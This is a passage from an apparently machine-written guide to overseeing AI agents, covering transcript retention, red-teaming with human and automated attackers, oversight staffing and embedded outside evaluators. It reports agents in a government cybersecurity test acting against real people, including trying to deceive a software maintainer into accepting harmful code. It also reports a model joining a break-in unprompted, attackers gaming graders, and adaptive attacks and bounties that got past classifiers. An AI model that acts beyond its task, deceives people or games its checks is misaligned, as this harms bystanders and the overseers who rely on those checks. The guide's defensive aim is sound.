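Anthropic could run those experiments because it had kept the full transcripts. A search depends on what the organisation chose to store months earlier, before anyone knew what to look for.

| What to store | Why a later search needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, including unreleased ones | To tell whether the model at fault is still in use, and where else it ran |
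| Every tool action and its result | To see what the agent did, whatever it wrote about it |
| Permissions, both as stated and as they really were | To pick out the runs in which the agent could have done harm |
| Human decisions, with names and reasons | To find flags that someone wrongly dismissed |
| Timestamps on a single clock | To put events in order and match them with another organisation's logs |

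Permissions are the easiest of these to record incorrectly. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that Claude had no internet access, so a log of only the instructions would have contained the same error. If the test software had recorded which runs actually had a connection, staff could have listed them all in July without sending an agent to search for them, and would probably have found the January incident along with the other three.

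The refund agent is allowed to refund up to $200, and its log should record whether the payment system applied that limit to each payment or to the whole order. The log should also name the clerk who approved a larger refund. Otherwise an engineer who searches for refunds above $200 can't tell which ones were approved and which were breaches. The stored records also need some proof that nobody has altered them since they were written.

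### How long to keep records, and who may read them

The incidents give a rough guide to how long an organisation should keep transcripts. A company that deleted them after 30 days would have lost those of the false police tip, which was discovered after 72 days, and the April break-in. Keeping transcripts for six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for companies that use high-risk systems, would have preserved the records of both, but not of the January incident, which staff found in August. A year would have been long enough for all of them. This guide is biased towards short periods because nobody can find an incident in transcripts that have already been deleted.

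Keeping test transcripts for years costs little beyond storage, since they mostly contain invented scenarios. Every kind of record that Anthropic lists in its wide search comes from its own testing, training and agents. Users' conversations are more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The longer a company keeps those conversations, the more there is for a thief to steal or a curious employee to read. Stored conversations are also subject to court orders. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. Agents are a newer risk. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

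Retention rules differ widely, even within one company. Under the consumer terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025, it keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows it to train models on them, and for 30 days if not. For business customers, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer scheme that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This is good for privacy, but if the monitoring misses an incident, Anthropic presumably has no transcript to search later, so a customer who wants to search past conversations has to keep its own logs.

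A sensible compromise is to keep records of the agent's actions for longer than customers' messages. The shop could store order numbers, amounts, permissions and timestamps for several years, and delete the messages after 90 days. Its engineer could then find every split refund since the agent started work, but for those more than 90 days old, she could no longer tell whether the customer had persuaded the agent to split the refund.

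Access to the records also needs limits. Software can read every transcript and show a reviewer only the passages it flags. The reviewer would need a colleague's agreement to open the rest of a conversation, and the record system should log each time someone does. In its 2026 security work, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data. The shop's staff may know some customers personally, so its reviewer could work from order numbers and see a name only when someone has to contact the customer.

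## Red-team trials: employees, outside testers and automated systems

Red-teamers try to cause failures before they occur in real use, in a setting where the damage is limited, whereas a search of stored transcripts can only find failures that have already happened. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through computer security to AI. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that automated attackers had outperformed people at parts of this work, so organisations now have to decide what they still need human testers for.

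### From a feared harm to a permanent test

Each cycle of a continuing red-team programme begins when somebody names a harm to test for. The furniture shop might choose "the agent refunds more than the customer paid". Testers then look for every route to that harm, including routes that avoid the agent. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that a team which attacks only the AI, or only the ordinary software around it, does not behave like a real adversary. So the shop should also let its testers attack the payment ledger and the page where clerks log in.

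The shop then sets the rules and scope of the test. It gives its testers a practice copy with invented orders, lists the systems they must leave alone, and names someone who can stop the test. It also decides what a real attacker could plausibly control. If a tester raises the refund limit using the shop's own administrator account, the attack is invalid because customers don't have access to that account. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes automated checks at OpenAI that reject invalid attacks of this sort.

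In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) of the security firm Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 public challenges run by the firm. Fewer than 2% of single attempts succeeded, yet people eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. A tester who gives up after ten attempts has therefore learned little, and testers should record how many attempts each finding took.

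Someone then has to grade the finding. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past the company's classifiers, automated filters that read users' questions and the model's replies and block dangerous material. Anthropic scored each answer by counting the specific details in it. On seven of the eight questions, the successful attacks scored lower on average than a model with no protection. Participants moved on as soon as they had passed a question, so they might have got more by persisting. Still, a tester can get past a safeguard without getting much dangerous help, so the grade should reflect both whether the safeguard failed and how much help the tester got.

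Anthropic could often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but expected a weakness in the basic design to take weeks or months to repair. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company ranks repairs by impact, feasibility and how far a risk exceeds its limits. While the shop waits for a slow repair, it can hold the affected refunds.

After the repair, testers should repeat the old attack and then try new ones designed to get round the repair. Skipping the new attacks is a serious mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of them, a fixed set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted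 attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

After a developer fixes a weakness, the attack that exposed it is still worth keeping as a permanent test, because it shows when a later update has undone the fix. A developer that also trains its model on red-team findings needs to keep some of them out of training, or its tests will only measure what the model has memorised. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half.

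OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one full cycle of testing and repair for an agent that uses a web browser. An automated attacker found a new class of attack. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against it, strengthened the safeguards around the agent and sent the update to users. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, so it expects to keep repeating the cycle.

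### Employees, bounty hunters and experts

Employees know how the system works, can read its logs, and can test a change on the day an engineer makes it. They also tend to share the assumptions of the people who built it. That may be why Anthropic's audits included nothing like the exercises that led to the break-ins it disclosed in July.

Outside testers bring variety; for example, OpenAI recruited more than 100 of them, who together spoke 45 languages, before releasing GPT-4o in 2024. A bug bounty can draw in more people, and the company pays little or nothing for the hours of those who fail. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak that worked across a range of dangerous questions. In its public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. At that pace, the top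 reward of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour.

A bounty directs participants towards the harms on its list, and those who notice a different problem have no financial reason to pursue it. Bounties also produce many reports to review.

Subject experts are most useful for judging the results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used AI judges and automatic detectors to decide whether its attacks had worked. The paper acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better, but notes that for some kinds of harm only a specialist could tell whether the output was really dangerous. For the refund agent, that specialist might be a fraud investigator. An engineer can confirm that the agent revealed part of a customer's record, but may not know whether a thief could use it.

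### What government testers bring

Governments employ intelligence and national security experts whom a company can't easily hire. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of voluntary testing by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers and found weaknesses before and after release.

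Anthropic concluded that deeper access led to better findings. It gave the testers unreleased safeguards and models with protection ranging from none to full. It also shared design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. The scores showed testers which failed attempts had come close to succeeding, while an ordinary user would see only refusals.

Testers with this much help will find weaknesses that most outsiders never would, so their success rate overstates the danger from a casual user. It is a better guide to what a well-funded and patient attacker could do. The access also creates a security risk, since anyone who stole those documents would learn how the defences work.

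The other lesson was to repeat the testing. Over several rounds, the government teams came to know the system well enough to find complicated weaknesses, and during critical periods they spoke to Anthropic's engineers daily. One finding led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. A consultant the shop hires for one week would spend much of it learning how refunds work.

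This is one company's account of a partnership it values, and Anthropic doesn't report how many weaknesses the testers would have found with less access. METR's repeat visits to OpenAI support the same conclusion, though.

### Twenty-three wins in 24 pairs

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could match the combined findings of its hundreds of bounty participants. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company was moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027. It finished on 6 October and announced the result on 19 October.

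Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties the company ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The human participants and the system worked on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, for a total of 24 pairs of question and classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

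Luck is unlikely to explain this. Results on the same question probably rise and fall together across the three generations, so the 24 pairs count as fewer than 24 independent trials. But even counting only the eight questions, a given side would win all eight about once in 256 tries if the two sides were equally good. The standard was also high, because the system had to match the best person each time, not the average one.

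The result is too narrow to show that machines are better red-teamers in general. The comparison covered only biological weapons, while the goal Anthropic set in February also included chemical ones. The comparison tested filters on what a model tells its users and did not test what an agent does on its own. People had written the eight questions beforehand, so the system did not have to work out which questions would be dangerous.

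Anthropic also built the system, chose the test and scored the results. The test was whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, which leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic has not yet explained how it scored the submissions or whether the system had learned from earlier ones. It plans to publish a longer account, which should answer some of these questions.

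Comparing only the best submissions also ignores how many different weaknesses were found. Suppose 40 people find 40 different weaknesses and the system finds another that works slightly better than any of them. The system wins the comparison, but a company that had cancelled its bounty would not know about the other 40.

The difference in speed may be smaller than it looks, because bounty hunters fit the work around jobs and sleep. The four people who answered all eight questions in the 2025 challenge each worked about 50 hours, close to the system's 24 to 48 hours. The tests were different, so this is only a hint, but bounty hunters probably weren't working for some of those "weeks to months". The delay still matters to a company with a release date.

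Anthropic still uses human testers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which the company updated on the day of the announcement, lists bug bounties alongside red-teaming and threat intelligence (watching for attacks that circulate elsewhere).

### How far other comparisons agree

OpenAI reported an even larger gap in July. Its model GPT-Red learned to attack by playing against other models, earning a reward when it made a defender fail. It was then tested on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, which differed from those it had trained on. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

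In the accompanying paper, Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which did not have the special training. With a single attempt it did about as well as people, and it did much better when it could practise on the target first, so practice explains part of GPT-Red's lead. Training also mattered, because on ten other tasks, with the same chance to practise, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

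Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. They also trained it less on long conversations, images and requests for forbidden content. But automated attackers can also find strategies that people have missed. The one that OpenAI built for its browser agent in 2025 found strategies that had appeared in neither its human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports.

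Mulla and colleagues found a smaller advantage for automation. People who used it solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. When manual testers succeeded, they were often faster, by a factor of about five on some challenges that required creative reasoning. But users chose their own methods, and those who wrote a program were probably already more skilled or more determined. The researchers also automatically labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who gave up after five minutes could count as a failure of manual testing. Users tried automation on a challenge in only about 5% of cases.

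Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still considered people the most effective attackers in October 2025. In their contest, more than 500 participants collectively broke every defence. Nine months later, OpenAI's figures suggested the opposite. The tasks and targets were different, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from the two results, but a manager planning a red team should be wary of any comparison more than a year old.

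Even a low failure rate can be a problem when an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports that about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still works against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A program can easily make 1,000 attempts, so the shop would also want to limit how often one customer can try.

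### When a test harms outsiders

Automated attackers can also act against targets outside the exercise. The UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes this happening in the institute's own tests. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, and the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

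Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which strayed in about a fifth of its 43 runs. That figure may be misleading, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert, whereas OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its own on 19 July. But the behaviour in AISI's runs had started on 25 July, and the alert did not come until 28 July. It came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitor on the exercise itself.

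The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure everything the models could do. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within scope, but agents also went out of scope in runs without that mistake. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Its staff must now justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitors that can block actions during a run, and checks that a task can be solved as intended.

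NIST, NSA and CISA set the condition for AI attackers that a stray action could not harm critical systems. An exercise with open internet access would struggle to meet this condition because nobody can list in advance what an agent might reach. The agencies leave the red-teaming of critical systems themselves to future work. For now, a hospital or power company would do best to use human testers on the real system and automated ones only on an isolated copy.

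Even a successful test can affect bystanders if it runs on a live system. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and one of the goals was to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red rehearsed in a simulation, then did it on the live system. Losing a snack does little harm, but the same test at the furniture shop could leave a family without its sofa, so the shop should test only with invented orders.

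A good automated attacker is dangerous if it leaks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, and a shop should guard its list of working attacks as carefully as its passwords.

### Decisions that stay with people

Choosing which harms to test for matters more as attacks become easier to carry out. On 15 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was its most robust model against prompt injection. Days earlier, the same model had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which no attacker had told it to do. These facts are compatible because a test of whether strangers can hijack a model does not measure what the model does when nobody interferes. Someone has to recognize that this behavior needs a separate test.

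People may also test the organisation's own checks. Anthropic did this with models it had deliberately made misaligned, to see whether its arguments for the safety of its models held up. It admits it did less of this than it had intended.

People are still needed to judge severity, partly because automated graders make mistakes, which an attacker rewarded by the grader will learn to exploit. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers used ambiguous rules to make the grader record a failure. When they replayed attacks from the human contest against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but human inspection showed that this was a mistake. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for the same reason.

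Fixes involve trade-offs that a red team can't settle. The rule against second refunds on one order would prevent the armchair case, but it would also delay a customer whose two chairs arrived broken on different days. An engineer can estimate how many customers that affects. The head of customer accounts, who answers for both the losses and the complaints, should decide whether the delay is worth it.

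The shop could divide the work like this:

| Who | What they do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks and an engineer | Choose harms to test, drawing on real complaints, and attack a practice copy | Before each change to the agent |
| An automated system | Repeats every past attack and tries variations, on the practice copy only | Every night |
| Outside testers, through a small bounty | Look for anything the shop has not thought of, with a prize for new kinds of harm | Twice a year |
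| A fraud investigator | Grades the findings that the engineer can't judge | When one comes up |
| Head of customer accounts | Decides which repairs to make and which risks to accept | Every week |

Running the automated system every night is only worthwhile if somebody deals with what it finds. If it produces 30 new findings a week, and each takes an hour to reproduce, grade and assign, that work fills most of one person's week before anyone has fixed anything. It also involves reading harmful material, which can wear people down.

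## Staffing records and outside reviews: who does the work and who checks it

Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If a fifth of their time goes to leave and training, each person covers 32 hours, so the seat takes 5.25 people and the organisation has to hire six. Those six can cover 192 hours, but if one resigns, the other five can cover only 160. That is eight hours short, so every week somebody has to work overtime or the seat is empty for a shift.

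Turnover makes a team smaller than its budget suggests. Suppose two of the six leave each year, and each replacement takes three months to hire and three to train. The team is then one person short on average, so the organisation would have to pay for seven posts to have six people working.

### Shifts and on-call rotas

People on a shift are awake and reading, while people on call do other work or sleep until an alert reaches them. An on-call rota costs far less, but it depends on the monitor, because people on call won't respond to a problem that sets off no alert.

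The best-known published guidance on such rotas is in Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by the engineers who keep the company's services running. These engineers spend at least half their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter on call. Google keeps two people on call at once, one as a backup, so a team in one place needs at least eight members, each on call for one week in four. A team split between two sites needs at least six at each. Most of their time goes to other work, so they aren't all extra hires.

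Google also sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because its engineers found that an incident takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause and writing it up. The six-hour average comes from websites and similar services, where a failure usually shows up on a graph. Someone who responds to an alert about an AI agent may have to read a long transcript just to find out whether anything is wrong. If each incident took 12 hours, the limit would be one per shift. A team that oversees agents should therefore measure its own hours per incident before copying Google's limit.

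On-call staff can meet OpenAI's 30-minute rule as long as they stay near a laptop. If an agent could do serious damage in the time it takes to wake someone, the organisation needs an automatic stop, however it schedules its staff.

### Cover for a small organisation

The furniture shop can't spare eight people, or even six. It can reduce the hours it has to cover, share a rota it already has, or pay someone else to watch at night.

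| Cover for one seat | Hours a week | People, at 32 hours each | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the clock | 168 | 5.25 | 6 |
| 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., every day | 112 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., every day | 84 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Office hours, Monday to Friday | 40 | 1.25 | 2 |

Stopping payments overnight is probably the best value. Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. the agent could keep answering questions but put refunds in a queue. At 60 an hour, about 480 refunds would be waiting by morning, or fewer if most customers are asleep. The agent could then pay them itself, so the clerks would have no extra work. Customers would wait up to eight hours longer for money that often takes days to reach their cards. A hospital could not do this with an agent that handles urgent messages.

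The shop may already have someone on call for its website, and that person could also take the agent's alerts. They could cut off the payment tool by following a page of instructions, without any knowledge of AI, and the engineer could look for the cause in the morning. If four people shared a rota without a backup, each would be on call a quarter of the time. That meets Google's limit, but if one of them fell ill, the other three would exceed it.

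A security firm could also watch the alerts at night. Its contract should let it stop the agent without asking permission, but not restart it. The shop should occasionally set off a practice alert at 3 a.m. to test the response. It should decide for itself which refunds are acceptable, because an outsider would have to guess.

### Burnout and distress

There is little research on people who oversee AI agents, so the nearest evidence comes from security staff and content moderators. In 2022 IBM published a survey of more than 1,100 security incident responders in ten countries. About two thirds said the work caused them stress or anxiety in daily life, and a similar share had sought help for their mental health. Sixty-eight percent said they commonly handled two or more incidents at once.

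The software company Tines surveyed 468 US security analysts the same year. It found that 71% felt some burnout and 64% thought they were likely to change jobs within a year. Probably far fewer than 64% left. Both companies sell help to overworked security teams, and neither survey shows how much worse these jobs are than others. Still, a manager can do something about the overlapping incidents, by putting a second person on call or sending fewer alerts.

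Disturbing material causes a different kind of strain. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed about 200 content moderators. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and distress was higher among those who saw distressing material more often. The link was weaker among moderators who had supportive colleagues and received feedback that their work mattered. A one-time survey can't show that support caused the difference, because distressed people may also view their colleagues less favorably. Still, such feedback is worth giving because it takes almost no effort.

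Few researchers have tested protective measures on moderators at work. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) is an exception. It reports that showing images in grey significantly changed the emotional impact of reviewing them, while reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. This is useful for teams that review pictures, but transcripts are mostly text, and greyscale would not make a written description of abuse less distressing.

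Red-teamers have an additional burden because they often have to play the attacker. A moderator reads threats that other people wrote, but a tester may spend an afternoon writing them to see how a model responds. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this can harm testers' mental health in distinct ways. They suggest borrowing measures from actors, therapists and conflict photographers, who also have to step in and out of upsetting roles. Their case rests on these comparisons, so managers can't use it to determine how many hours of such work are safe or which measures help most.

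The shop's reviewers mostly read about armchairs, so boredom is a bigger risk to them than trauma. A laboratory that tests whether AI systems will help with biological weapons or child abuse has to plan for both boredom and trauma, even if software writes the attacks.

### When a company dissolves a team

A reorganisation can also eliminate a well-staffed team. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. CNBC reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had dissolved the team, and in October 2024 that it had disbanded another, which advised on readiness for very capable AI. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, wrote on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power, a problem that a headcount in spring 2024 would not have shown.

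In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The source is *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated news summary in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. The summary does not identify the groups that took over the work or give OpenAI's reasons, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the dissolution itself. The monitor classes the event as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so.

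Dissolving the team does not necessarily mean abandoning its rules. OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles severe risks, and two bodies that can take up safety concerns, a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January, mentions all three, and they could outlast the team. Routine testing and monitoring, which these bodies need in order to know when there is something to decide, are most likely to suffer.

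Spreading that work across teams has advantages, since a risk specialist who sits with the engineers training a model will hear about changes sooner than one in a separate department. But the specialist may then report to someone with a launch date to meet. Dividing one team's duties among several others also creates more gaps between groups, and such gaps hurt OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

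A company that dissolves such a team could answer most of these worries with a short list of each duty, who used to do it, who does it now, and when the new owner first did it. That date matters most because it is easy to reassign a duty and then never perform it. The shop needs the same list if its only engineer resigns, or nobody will replay old failures after the next model update.

### Auditors by the end of December

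Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Both promises are part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. A company could also meet the first half of the deadline by renaming an existing team. For OpenAI, it will be useful to learn in January which staff now do the Preparedness team's work and whether they have any other job.

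### Six evaluators in Anthropic's offices

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access before the deadline. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

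Сизов (2026) gives the terms in Ukrainian in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The six can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

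Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to argue that evaluators should work inside companies because outside tests come too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The trouble at OpenAI arose much earlier in development, mainly in a research model that would never have reached them. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and no test of the model alone can reveal that. Apollo evaluates AI models and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it stands to gain if companies agree, but its argument is right about the breach.

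Keeping one seat filled around the clock also takes six people, so METR's team can't watch Anthropic's work as it happens. It can pick a question, pull the records, talk to the people involved and write up the answer. This is valuable, but it is closer to a series of investigations than to supervision.

Access alone doesn't make the findings reliable. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. A second evaluator should be able to run the same test and get the same answer. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating its models.

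Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is much larger than the METR one. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said in September that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for this work while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better.

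Anthropic's October criteria require an evaluator to hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture and METR may not fully meet these criteria. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the unit that does the evaluating may still feel dependent on Anthropic. METR takes no fee, but its team relies on Anthropic for desks and laptops. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

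### Two reviews of one risk report

METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on its own models, under very different conditions. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before the new access began. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers adjusted some wording and improved part of their method, but changed no conclusions.

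The second review came out on 5 November, together with a longer study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR had a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. METR's longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers.

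The October review was no freer than the November one, although it had fewer redactions. Its reviewers could see only what Anthropic had written down, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing anything. In November the reviewers saw material that would be valuable to rivals, so Anthropic had much more to remove. A review without redactions may mean only that the reviewers saw nothing sensitive.

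Anthropic's reason is believable, since an account of how one company speeds up its research would help others do the same. But the same reason could be given for withholding evidence that made Anthropic look bad, and readers can't tell which kind was withheld. METR tried to deal with this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have read it differently can't see it.

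The redaction rights also look wider than those Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. In October it referred to narrow categories set in advance, but for the November assessment it could redact any non-public information. Perhaps the two organisations had agreed on the assessment separately, but Anthropic should still explain the difference, because the narrow categories are a large part of what makes the arrangement credible.

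The deeper access did produce a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build next, more than on its current models. METR had raised the question publicly five days earlier, though the timing doesn't prove that its review influenced the filing.

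### Is METR a real check?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

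Gyges questions METR's independence, citing its own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also notes that Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, gave money to a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

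The staffing complaint is about METR's size. METR had told the press that it employed about 35 people, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's review and take away any authority it has, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

METR says it discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove, and it refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. But it doesn't deny using a significant amount of free model access. An evaluator has to run the models, but it could pay for them. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, records around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. The free credits it used for the investigation at OpenAI come to less than 1% of that. METR's total use of free models is surely much larger, but it could at least pay for the models it uses when it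 investigates a particular company.

METR's record is a better defence against the charge of bias than its policies are. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in the November review. Reviewers too friendly to criticise the company would presumably have avoided both. This doesn't rule out subtler bias, such as giving a friend's ambiguous evidence the benefit of the doubt, and the November assessment had plenty of ambiguous evidence.

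According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and found several new weaknesses. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A small team can therefore show that a monitor has weaknesses, but it can't establish that a company of thousands has kept all its promises, because that requires checking a great deal of ordinary work in which nothing went wrong. METR now lists 27 technical staff and can hire more with its $71 million, but it would have to hire an enormous number to do that much checking.

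Adding evaluators also creates a security risk, because it gives anyone who wants Anthropic's secrets another organisation to attack. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Some people at METR share part of the criticism. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement, denies that METR audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR did its work on those models under confidentiality agreements, and the work did not amount to meaningful oversight. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* just after Gyges's article, in a personal capacity and not in reply to it. Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make structured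 claims about risk that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI evaluator often has to decide what the rules should have been, whereas a financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with agreed rules.

If Cotra is right, replacing METR with a large accounting firm would help less than Gyges suggests. Such a firm would have fewer friends at Anthropic, but it would still have to judge evidence that experts interpret differently. It would be well suited to narrower questions, such as whether monitors ran on every evaluation last month, because checking records takes many careful people more than it takes AI specialists.

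No one has really answered the objection that outside evaluators lack authority. Since October, METR has been able to publish without Anthropic's consent, but it can't order anyone to stop a training run. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, though it could make that harder by signing a contract with a fixed term, a long notice period and a right for the evaluators to publish a final report. Even then, Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors would be overstated, because their power comes from the law.

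### Ways for staff to raise a concern

Employees usually know about a problem before any outsider does, so they need somewhere to take it when their manager disagrees. OpenAI's policy, for example, covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and forbids retaliation. The compliance team runs a reporting line that accepts anonymous messages, and it can reply without learning who sent them. Staff can also report to a government authority without telling OpenAI first.

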